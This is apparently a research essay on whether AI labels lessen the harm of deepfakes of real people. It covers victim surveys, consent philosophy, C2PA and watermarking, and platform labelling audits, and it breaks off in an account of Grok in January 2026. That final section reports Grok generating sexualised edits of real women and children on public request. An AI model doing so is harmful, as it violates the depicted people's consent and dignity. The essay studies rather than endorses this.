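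The figures by sex also seem to conflict. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that women make up about 99% of the people shown in pornographic deepfake videos online. Both could be roughly right, because counts of public videos can include the same famous women many times, while surveys also capture private blackmail. Two of the Australian victims described such blackmail after video calls with strangers. All these surveys predate the sexualised edits that users obtained from the chatbot Grok.

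### What other people think a label excuses

Survey experiments come closer to testing the label, although they ask bystanders rather than victims. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos made without the depicted person's consent. They varied whether the videos were pornographic and whether they were labelled as fictional.

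For pornographic videos, the label did not make the conduct seem less wrong. Participants considered the videos extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for their makers. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

Umbach and colleagues found that respondents judged deepfakes less harshly than real intimate material. The respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing real intimate material scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. This conflicts with Kugler and Pace's result less than it seems to, because Kugler and Pace compared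 making and sharing a deepfake with only sharing a real video, so people had two acts to blame in the deepfake case and one in the other.

Umbach and colleagues also asked respondents how strongly they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake pornography, without permission. Average agreement ranged from 1.4 to 1.8 across the ten countries, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The question described the video as fake, so respondents evidently thought a person could have good reason to be upset about a video known to be false. They may still have imagined an audience that didn't know it was fake.

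Lack of consent seems to explain much of this disapproval. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of *Violation of my body* describes a survey in which 315 Americans read scenarios that varied what the maker did, why, and how they knew the person depicted. Participants considered sexual deepfakes far less acceptable than other depictions made without consent, and their most common reason for finding a depiction unacceptable was that the person had not agreed to it. Adding a label does not mean the person agreed, though it is a separate question whether a depiction is wrong in itself if nobody believes it is real.

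Kugler and Pace's participants found non-pornographic videos substantially less wrong when they carried a label, and also when they did not show discreditable conduct such as illegal drug use. People would therefore probably object to a labelled picture of the politician's arrest less than to an unlabelled version, but more than to a labelled picture of the same politician eating lunch. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between labelled and unlabelled videos. Viewers have seen many more deepfakes since 2021, which could have made them more tolerant of labelled ones or more tired of them.

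Bystanders' ratings are a poor measure of what victims feel. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) varied the sex and race of the victim in an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants thought men were less harmed than women, and Black women less harmed than white or Asian women. Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In a British survey by the consultancy Crest Advisory, 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most considered crimes such as phone theft more harmful. One in four of the 1,700 respondents saw nothing wrong with making and sharing such images without consent, or felt neutral about it, according to Turner's report on the survey for the news site Digit.

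### The missing comparison

No known study compares how distressed victims are with and without a label. Flynn and colleagues did not make this comparison, and researchers would find it hard to justify making sexual deepfakes of people to test it. Research on children has a similar gap. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites evidence from Thorn that victims feel humiliated and lose their sense of control over their own image even when the material is entirely synthetic, but it does not separate material that viewers knew was fake from material they thought was real. Researchers could instead ask adult victims whether the image had a label and whether that made any difference to them.

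There also appears to be no study of how people feel after appearing in non-sexual deepfakes without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated scenes of drug use among the ways to damage someone's career or drive them out of public life, but it does not measure the effects of such attacks. In a 2025 Boston University poll, *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media*, 84% of Americans agreed that the law or other measures should protect people from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. The result shows wide concern about consent, but not how much a label would relieve it.

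One of the women Sultana and colleagues interviewed is a partial example. She and a former boyfriend had used an app to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After she married someone else, the former boyfriend sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that this would end the marriage. She had agreed to make the videos, but not to this use of them. A label might have told her husband the scenes were artificial, but he would still have learned that she had made them with another man.

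A fake arrest picture would not cause sexual shame in the way Flynn and colleagues' interviewees described, but the person depicted might still have to prove it false. A politician can deny it and expect newspapers to print the denial, but a teacher shown hitting a pupil would have to convince the school and the parents. A label they trusted could make that much easier.

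## Is it wrong to depict someone without consent if nobody is deceived?

Even if everyone who sees a fabricated picture reads and believes the label, and thinks no worse of the person shown, that person may still object that nobody had the right to make it. Philosophers have defended this objection in several ways, mostly in work on sexualised deepfakes. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) points to a growing body of research finding that the main harm comes from making and circulating such images without consent, not from deceiving viewers. But some of the philosophers' arguments depend on deception more than they seem to, and it is less clear how well any of them applies to non-sexual images, such as a picture of a politician in handcuffs.

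### A right over one's digital face and voice

The best-known argument for such a right comes from de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We must respect other people's will, and never use them merely as means to our own ends.
2. A person's face and voice are part of who they are, and other people know them by these features.
3. A deepfake that shows people in ways they would object to uses realistic copies of their face or voice against their will.
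4. Such a deepfake therefore wrongs them, by violating their "right to digital self-representation".

The first premise is Kant's. The second draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a person is a body rather than having one. De Ruiter needs both because Kant identifies a person with their mind, which makes it hard to explain why misusing someone's face is so serious. The right covers only "hyper-realistic" footage to which the person depicted would object, so it doesn't give people full control over how others portray them.

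The four steps do not require a viewer to believe the footage. De Ruiter treats deception and the maker's intentions as separate questions, and accepts that an explicit warning can prevent deception. Even a warning and consent together may not make a depiction acceptable. In one of de Ruiter's examples, an extremist politician's campaign team secretly orders a fake recording of its own candidate making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The candidate has agreed to it, and the recording is recognisably fake so that the candidate can disown it, but it is still an attempt to win votes by raising ethnic tension.

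One part of de Ruiter's case, the idea of "persona plagiarism" adapted from Diakopoulos and Johnson, seems to depend on deception. An ordinary plagiarist takes credit for someone else's words, whereas the maker of a deepfake credits their own invention to the person it shows. A plagiarist can correct the record by adding a citation, and a label seems to do much the same for a deepfake. The victims de Ruiter quotes also feared that people would believe the videos, so their distress is not clear evidence that deepfakes would still wrong them if nobody was deceived.

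### Relationships, forced denials and false memories

Kirkpatrick (2026) explains in *Deepfakes at face value* that the philosophers Story and Jenkins base their argument on people's interest in managing their own relationships. They argue that this interest gives us a right that others not tamper with our social identity, which is roughly who other people take us to be. Distributing a deliberately false representation of us without our consent tampers with that identity, so on their view it is wrong unless something more important justifies it.

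How far a label answers this argument depends on whether viewers who know a picture is false still see the person as they did before. The warnings Clark and Lewandowsky tested removed only part of a deepfake's effect, so a label may leave some of the tampering in place. If a label removed this effect completely, the argument would give little reason to object to a labelled picture.

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) argues that a deepfake can harm its target even if nobody believes it. A deepfake can force its target to speak, if only to deny it, and being forced to speak harms people as speakers, whatever the consequences. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, after the philosophers' term for acts performed in speaking, such as promising or denying.

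They illustrate this with an old and almost certainly untrue story about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly wanted to make an opponent deny having sex with pigs. In their updated version, someone circulates a deepfake of a politician doing this. Most people realise it is probably fake, but comedians joke about it and journalists ask coded questions until the politician calls a press conference to deny it. If a trusted label made people certain it was fake, journalists would have no reason to ask, but comedians could still joke about it.

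A label would help more in Rini and Cohen's other example. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and de Rossi chose not to deny or discuss her sexuality. They imagine a deepfake from that time in which she appears to come out. Respectable newspapers would have treated it as news, and she would have had to confirm it or lie. If the video had carried a label that journalists trusted, they would have had no announcement to ask her about.

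The most speculative harm that Rini and Cohen describe is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone keeps altering videos of a person's life until that person no longer trusts their memory. They cite an experiment in which people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many made up reasons why they might have cheated. The abuse works only if the target doesn't know which videos are fake, so a label that the target saw and trusted would prevent it.

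### Wrongs that need no audience

Rini and Cohen also describe a harm that requires no false belief, which they call virtual domination. It is wrong to treat a person as a thing with no will of their own, and people who order a sexual deepfake of a particular woman treat her this way. Rini and Cohen say these people choose the acts she performs as casually as pizza toppings. People who order such a video already know it is fake, so a label makes no difference. This argument is weaker against the arrest picture, which may express contempt for the politician but does not treat them as a sexual plaything.

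In the version of Carl Öhman's "pervert's dilemma" that Kirkpatrick discusses, B makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that A has put online. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thinks most people would say that B has done something wrong, although they would not usually condemn a private sexual fantasy about A. But it is hard to name a morally relevant difference here between the deepfake and the fantasy.

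Öhman argues that making a pornographic deepfake, even in private, takes its moral significance from a wider social system that reduces women to sexual objects. A label is irrelevant when the only viewer is the person who made the video. Kirkpatrick objects that the same kind of deepfake would seem to wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man too, so gender oppression may explain why most such videos are especially bad, but not why making them is wrong in the first place. Öhman's argument is also of little help with depictions that aren't sexual.

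*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) argues that making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent wrongs that person, whether or not it deceives or harms anyone. Making pornography of someone requires their consent, which is separate from their consent to any act it shows. For example, a couple who have sex in a rented flat have not agreed to be filmed by the owner's hidden camera. An image is "of" a person if others can identify them in it or if it derives from a photograph of them, and a deepfake can meet both conditions.

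Benn suggests extending the argument to advertisements and fabricated political speeches, but gives no general test for which uses of an image require consent. Anyone applying the argument to the arrest picture would have to explain why the picture is more like pornography than like an unflattering cartoon.

Kirkpatrick's own argument applies to every kind of deepfake. People have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice, and how. This interest matters for its own sake, as a landowner's say over who crosses a field matters even when a trespasser does no damage. Using someone's face and voice to generate a performance they never gave takes that decision away from them, so an unauthorised deepfake is wrong even if it is harmless. Kirkpatrick says a disclaimer does not help, "just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible".

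The comparison with forgery comes from a case in which A owes B £50. Before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The sum is correct, but B has still wronged A by taking over A's authority to make the payment.

This example is less convincing for labelled pictures. B meant the cheque to pass as genuine. If B had written "imitation of A's signature" across it, no bank would have paid out, and B probably would not have forged anything. Kirkpatrick replies that a forgery remains a wrong even when the bank spots it, but the forger has still tried to deceive the bank. The comparison with trespass avoids this difficulty, because people can trespass openly. But it works only if control over pictures of one's face is like control over one's land, which is the point in dispute.

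The case against labelled sexualised deepfakes is strong because several independent arguments support it and none depends on viewers being deceived. The case against other labelled depictions relies mostly on de Ruiter and Kirkpatrick, whose premises are easier to reject. The public seems to draw a similar line, since in Kugler and Pace's study, labels softened participants' judgements only of non-pornographic videos.

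### Novels, caricatures and lookalikes

Novelists put real politicians into invented scenes, cartoonists draw them and actors impersonate them, usually without asking. Kirkpatrick adds everyday examples, such as a customer showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or a hobbyist painting a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public picture. Few people think these acts are wrong. If a label removes the deception, anyone who objects to labelled deepfakes needs to identify some other difference between them and these acts.

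De Ruiter argues that the wrong lies in using a real person's digital likeness. A novelist or cartoonist makes up a story, and a film camera records actors who took part in the fiction, but a deepfake's maker builds the fiction from the face or voice of someone who did not take part. Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting people from simulating them. A painter interprets the subject through skill and perception, while an AI generator processes the subject's features as raw material.

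The two tests give different results. If someone uses AI to turn a politician's photograph into a crude caricature, de Ruiter's right doesn't seem to apply, because the result isn't realistic, but Kirkpatrick's seems to apply, because the software has used the politician's features. Kirkpatrick would permit a hand-painted portrait that nobody could tell from a generated photograph, though the person in it might wonder why the tool matters so much.

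One of the court cases Kirkpatrick cites suggests that whether an imitation requires consent doesn't depend only on the tool used to make it. The snack company Frito-Lay hired a singer to imitate Tom Waits in a radio advertisement, and in 1992 a US appeals court upheld Waits's claim against it, even though no machine had processed his voice. But the case concerned advertising, so it doesn't show that impersonators generally need permission.

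Perhaps the difference is one of degree, since a photorealistic image makes a stronger impression than a paragraph in a novel and is harder to dismiss. Dan's experiment gives this some support. Fake scandal videos did more harm than text in it, although viewers may have believed the videos. On this view, the wrong again depends on the depiction's effects, so a label that reduced those effects would also reduce the wrong.

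It also makes realism important, and realism has no sharp boundary. Benn notes that photographers were combining negatives as early as the 1850s, that Victorian studios slimmed customers' waists in photographs, and that a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture. Benn uses this history against anyone who would require consent for photographs but not for altered images. If someone secretly photographs a person naked, adding a filter does not remove the need for that person's consent. The link between an image and a person does break if, for example, the image takes only the colour of a single pixel from the person's photograph, but Benn leaves open where the boundary lies. That uncertainty matters little for a photorealistic arrest picture, which is far from any plausible boundary.

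An image is harder to condemn if nobody else sees it. Story and Jenkins, as quoted by Kirkpatrick, say it is "not obvious" that people who make deepfake pornography and keep it strictly to themselves do anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick answers that some wrongs are harmless. If you promise not to photograph a friend and then do it secretly, you have wronged them even if they never find out. But in Öhman's case of a private deepfake, nobody has made a promise, so the reply depends on accepting that the person depicted already has authority over such images. Kirkpatrick admits there is a stalemate between people who feel that the maker has done wrong and people who don't.

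A company can leave that stalemate unresolved, because it cannot guarantee that an image will stay private, as Öhman's case requires. Unlike a fantasy, a generated image is a file that its owner can share and a thief can steal. Rini and Cohen accept that deepfakes create almost no harm that people couldn't already cause with forged letters and doctored photographs, but they reply that jilted lovers and bored teenagers can now cause such harm without any special skill.

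### What consent covers

If consent makes a depiction acceptable, much depends on what the person agreed to. Kirkpatrick holds that people can consent even to a deepfake that will harm them, just as they can let someone use their property in a way that harms them. De Ruiter would accept some deepfakes without explicit permission if the maker has no reason to expect the person to disapprove. That might excuse the husband in one of de Ruiter's examples, who made a video of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show.

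Agreeing to appear in a photograph or film is different from agreeing to let someone generate new ones. In *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing*, Mundy (2026) uses the release form for the television contest America's Got Talent as an example, and asks what would happen if companies holding such broad rights used them to make deepfakes. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, has argued in court that it owns players' likeness rights forever. A singer who signs a release before an audition knows roughly what the cameras will record, but can't predict what a generator might show them doing 20 years later.

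Kirkpatrick tests the distinction with an extreme case. A pornographic actor has performed a scene in a film that is widely available with the actor's consent. Someone then re-enacts the scene frame by frame with a body double and adds the actor's face. The result shows only what the actor really did and reveals nothing new. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, who agreed to perform in one film but did not agree to let others manufacture performances. Such a wrong would be hard to explain if consent were only a way to control information about oneself.

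Clicking "accept" on a website's terms of service is also weak consent because, as Benn argues, users often don't understand what they are agreeing to and cannot realistically refuse services they need. Sexual images require an even higher standard of consent. Nobody can consent on another person's behalf, and Benn doubts that people can sign a "blank cheque" even for themselves.

According to the law firm DDG, permission to use a person's image in France must state the purpose, duration and context, and French courts interpret it strictly. The firm discusses AI videos of the French YouTuber Tibo InShape, some of them playful parodies and others racist or misogynistic. In its view, someone who gives permission on a platform such as OpenAI's Sora does not give up control over every later use.

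People may also withdraw their consent. A service can then stop making new depictions of them, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) lists the limits of revocable consent among the problems of governing consumer services that copy people's faces and voices. Whether existing videos should come down depends partly on what the person promised. An actor who was paid for a film can't usually demand that cinemas stop showing it, but someone who let friends use their face for fun, without pay, has made no such commitment.

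Suppose Marta lets a friend use her stored face to generate a video for a birthday party, in which she loses an arm-wrestling match to a penguin. A few months later, the friend has joined a campaign against a new tram line and uses the same stored face for an advertisement in which Marta urges people to vote no. The words "AI-generated" stay on the screen throughout, and every viewer understands that she never said it.

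Marta agreed in June to a joke for a party. The advertisement comes three months later and has a different purpose and audience. If she had asked her friend in July to delete her face, the advertisement would also have gone against that request. But she didn't need to withdraw her permission, because it never covered political use.

Suppose Marta does oppose the tram line, so the advertisement gives her no opinion she doesn't hold. De Ruiter would ask whether she objects to appearing in it, and a café owner with customers on both sides of the argument probably would. For Kirkpatrick, the fact that nobody asked her is enough to make it wrong, just as B had no right to write A's cheque even for the correct sum. Rini and Cohen would point out that, even with the label, customers may now ask Marta how she is voting, and she will have to tell them, lie or visibly avoid the question.

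A service that records only that Marta once said yes would generate the advertisement. To refuse it, the service would need a record of what she agreed to and a way to detect that a request for a political message falls outside it. Even then, the friend could post the old penguin video with the caption "Don't let the tram beat you". Marta could fairly complain about that too, but against her friend, because she had agreed to everything the generator made.

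## Do labels stay on the content, and do viewers see them?

In the experiments on warnings, researchers showed participants the warning directly. On a social network, viewers usually see an automatic label only if the generator marks the file, the mark is still there when someone posts the file, and the platform reads the mark and displays a notice. People can also label their own posts, but someone who wants to deceive viewers won't.

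### A signed record inside the file

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and OpenAI. It calls the signed record a Content Credential. If the politician's arrest picture came from a generator that follows the standard, the process would go like this:

1. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture, including which tool made it, when, and that the tool was an AI system.
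2. It adds a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single pixel.
3. It signs the list with a private key and embeds the signed record in the file.
4. If the user edits the picture with software that follows the standard, the software adds a signed record of the edit. If the user combines several pictures, the new record includes the history of each one.
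5. When the user uploads the picture, the platform checks the signature with a matching public key, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and calculates the hash again. If everything matches, the platform can read the statement about AI and label the post.

Altering the picture or the record breaks the match, so software can detect the tampering. But anyone can delete the whole record, which leaves a file that looks like any other picture without one. The coalition's own answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", because credentials are optional.

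A valid credential shows where a file came from and what has happened to it, but not whether the picture is truthful. Platforms don't have to show viewers this information. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who worked on the standard, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

### A watermark in the pixels

SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is a faint pattern in the pixels or audio. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so it can preserve a watermark but not a Content Credential. But a watermark holds much less information. It can show that a particular company's tool made a picture, but not how anyone edited it afterwards. The C2PA standard lets developers combine the two, so that if someone deletes the Content Credential from a file, software can use the watermark to find a stored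 copy.

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its audio has only SynthID. Also in May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported that over 100 billion images and videos had SynthID. An earlier Google post, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, reported 20 billion marked items.

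OpenAI tells users who want a visible mark on an image to ask for one in the prompt. The user who requests an arrest picture "clearly marked as AI" is therefore asking for a mark that ChatGPT doesn't add by default.

### Where the signals disappear

Taking a screenshot removes a file's metadata, and changing the file's format or size can too. Watermarks are more durable, but OpenAI warns that compression, cropping, added noise and format conversion can weaken them, and that an audio clip may be too short for detection. So when OpenAI's public checking tool finds no signal, the company draws no conclusion about where the file came from.

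Platforms also remove metadata themselves. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them again where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own signal to files it had labelled. If someone downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have little evidence that it is AI-generated.

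A platform can miss an intact label if it checks for a different kind. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains a simpler metadata tag for AI-made content, which Meta AI uses instead of a Content Credential. In March 2026, Instagram seemed to check for this tag but not for C2PA data, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked for both but could not read the version of C2PA that Google used. The IPTC recommends that every generator include both the tag and C2PA data.

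On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether social media platforms automatically label AI-generated images and videos. They asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools could not make both. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube because it did not accept the images. They checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

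| Tool | Content Credentials (C2PA) | SynthID | Uploads labelled by the platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Yes | No | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata only | No | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | Yes | No | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata only | No | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Image only | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | Yes | No | 4 of 7 |
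| Luma | No | No | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata only | No | 1 of 7 |

Only Google, OpenAI and Runway used both signals, and OpenAI's video had no SynthID watermark. TikTok still left the OpenAI and Runway files unlabelled. Luma's two files had a visible mark but no machine-readable signal. Someone planning a malicious deepfake can choose a tool that adds no signal.

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Without Luma's files, the figure is 34 of 52 (about 65%), which is a fairer measure of how platforms treat files with standard signals. Instagram labelled the most, but six of its 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which viewers must open to read.

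### Comparing the upload tests

Indicator had already run two similar tests. In the first, published in October 2025, its journalists posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. For the second, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis posted more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only one of the eight apps told users the video wasn't real.

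| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's improvement is probably real, although the two columns come from different mixes of tools and Mantzarlis found that even the device used for uploading affected the result. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Mantzarlis had used, including C2PA-marked files from Google and OpenAI. It had probably started reading C2PA data since his test.

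In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. One video is weak evidence of a decline, and the whole September test used only one file of each type from each tool, all posted from a single new account.

### Deepfakes already in circulation

Upload tests cover new files that nobody has tampered with. To study deepfakes that people actually encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms in late August 2026. They searched for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five words about AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, with at least two judging each one.

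Of the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, 43 were identified as deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) carried a platform's AI label. That figure seems to include labels that creators added using the platform's feature. In the full collection, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

With only 43 deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 47%, and the samples for each platform are even smaller. Labelling rates for AI-generated content from these searches, including deepfakes, ranged from 20% to 50% across platforms, but the samples are too small to rank the platforms.

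The researchers followed the European Commission's broad definition of a deepfake, so they counted fabricated war footage alongside fake videos of politicians, and there is no separate rate for depictions of real people. They also classified a post as artificial only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had not identified as artificial carried an AI label. The true labelling rate could be higher or lower than 33%.

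The 59 deepfakes in the sample with view counts had a median of 160,000 views. They included labelled ones and some from the AI-related searches, so the median does not show how many people saw an unlabelled fake. The platforms' recommendation systems also helped select the posts and probably favoured popular ones.

Earlier audits by the research group AI Forensics seem to show similar results. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and on less than a quarter of Instagram's. A follow-up, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, examined 354 TikTok accounts that posted mostly AI-made material. It found that 55% of their AI content had no label and that TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%.

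None of these figures is directly comparable to the 33%. AI Forensics looked at AI content of all kinds, including obvious fantasy, and its first audit counted AI hashtags in captions as labels, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not. The 354 accounts published large amounts of AI material, so they provide little evidence about a single malicious post from an ordinary account. The upload tests all measured how platforms treat files known to be artificial, but the people behind circulating deepfakes may already have removed the signals.

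### How many viewers notice

Some labels are not directly visible when a viewer sees a post. Of the labels Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their full collection, all those on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description. Some AI-made posts had a mark in the picture itself, but it was often only a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right-hand corner.

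The largest published figures on how people use labels come from Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times, and users tapped it or took some other action just over 60 million times, or about six times per 100,000 displays. Many people may have read the label without tapping it, but Meta counts a "view" whenever the label appears on a screen, so the number of views doesn't show how many people noticed it.

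NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) reports a Reuters Institute survey in which most people followed the news daily, but only 19% said they saw AI labels on news stories each day. The survey can't show whether the rest missed labels or read stories that had none.

### How much false belief labels remove

These findings and the experiments on warnings together give a rough estimate of how much labels reduce false belief overall. Suppose 600 people would believe a set of deepfakes if none were labeled. If a third of the deepfakes carry a label, the labels reach 200 of those people. If the labels stop half of them from believing the deepfakes, the number of believers falls from 600 to 500, a reduction of one-sixth.

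This assumes that labelled and unlabelled deepfakes attract equally large and gullible audiences. But posts in the audit averaged 8 million views, 50 times the median, so a few posts had most of the audience. The reduction could be far larger than a sixth if those few carried labels, or close to nothing if they didn't.

"Half" is also an optimistic figure. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning had roughly that effect, but on judgements of guilt, which are not quite the same as believing that a video is real. If we replace "half" with the reduction of about a third that Spearing and colleagues' warning achieved for a credible witness, labels would remove only a ninth of the false belief.

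Participants in both studies could also easily read the warning before the video started. A platform label is a few small words on or near a post that the viewer may scroll past in a second. If only half of viewers notice it, the reduction falls from a sixth to a twelfth. The label's design matters even when people notice it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which every label design led people to think the content was artificial, but they trusted some designs more than others.

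The calculation also leaves out the effect of labels on trust in unlabelled images. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, labels raised that trust by about a fifth as much as they lowered trust in labelled images. If unlabelled deepfakes gained the full increase, the overall reduction would fall from a sixth to a tenth. That is probably too pessimistic, because genuine photographs seemed to gain most of the trust.

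A more serious problem for the person depicted is that the most harmful deepfakes are probably the least likely to carry a label, because people who want viewers to believe a fake have every reason to remove the signals that it is AI-generated. Average labelling rates don't show this difference because they combine honest and dishonest posters. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among posts from the AI-related searches, where the creators had often said openly that they were using AI.

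### Rising coverage, and signals that viewers never see

Supporters of labels can reply that these figures describe a system that is still being developed. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the AI content in Indicator's second test than in its first, and Instagram seems to have improved since. In the AI Forensics audits, most labels came from creators, but platforms now add many more automatically. If platforms labelled every deepfake and viewers noticed every label, the same calculation would give a reduction of one-half instead of one-sixth.

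Platforms have also tightened their practices during 2026, as new legal duties took effect in the EU. In May, YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it would place labels for realistic AI content directly below long videos and on top of short ones. It also began to detect such content automatically when creators don't disclose it. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as when C2PA metadata shows that AI made the entire video. Deleting that metadata before uploading therefore makes the label easier to remove.

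X did not require creators to label AI content when Rijsbosch and colleagues checked its rules in August. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November X was testing automatic detection and labelling.

In September, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called its deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). In early December, Meta announced that realistic AI images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook must carry a label. Instagram's rule for creators had not previously covered images.

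Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that, under the new policy, Meta will limit the reach of undisclosed AI content it detects and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it. These penalties give creators a reason to disclose, which a label alone does not. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the policy well, given how much harmful AI video it has failed to remove. Enforcement also depends on Meta recognising AI content after its creator has removed the signals that identify it.

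Hidden signals can also help when no viewer sees a label. Google and OpenAI now let other organisations run automated checks for their signals, so a platform could screen uploads and send suspicious ones to a moderator. A fact-checker can use a watermark to expose a fake, as news agencies did with the Maduro picture. A positive result identifies the company whose tool was used but not the person who made the picture, so a victim might still need the company's help to find that person.

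For the person in a sexualised deepfake, removal matters more than a label, and platforms remove a lot of synthetic material. Instagram removed or demoted almost everything it had tagged as synthetic media, according to its reports to an EU database of moderation decisions from January 2025 to September 2026. The database doesn't show how Instagram found the material or how much it missed.

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether the deepfakes they had collected were still online two to four weeks later. Three were gone from TikTok and one from Instagram, though the researchers could not tell whether the platform or the creator had deleted them. All the deepfakes on X were still up, including four sexual ones that X had age-restricted.

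## What happened when Grok edited photographs of people on request?

Labels matter most when viewers might mistake a fake picture for a real one. In January 2026, Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on the social network X in reply to public requests. Because the requests were public, few viewers needed a label to recognise the pictures as artificial.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which built it into X in December 2024. When users mention Grok's account in a public thread, it replies there. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites research that found most people use it this way to look things up, check facts or argue. In 2025 the company launched Grok Imagine, a picture and video generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Late that December, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that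 other people had posted, Fortune (2026) reported. The Independent dates the editing feature to 29 December.

### From one joke to 4.4 million images

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok made more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's posts probably encouraged people to use Grok's image editor, but it had launched only two days earlier, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the posts caused.

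Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. At the peak, people used it this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. One woman, Julie Yukari, had posted a New Year's Eve photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. Olson (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* that AI-made nude pictures of her had spread across X within hours.

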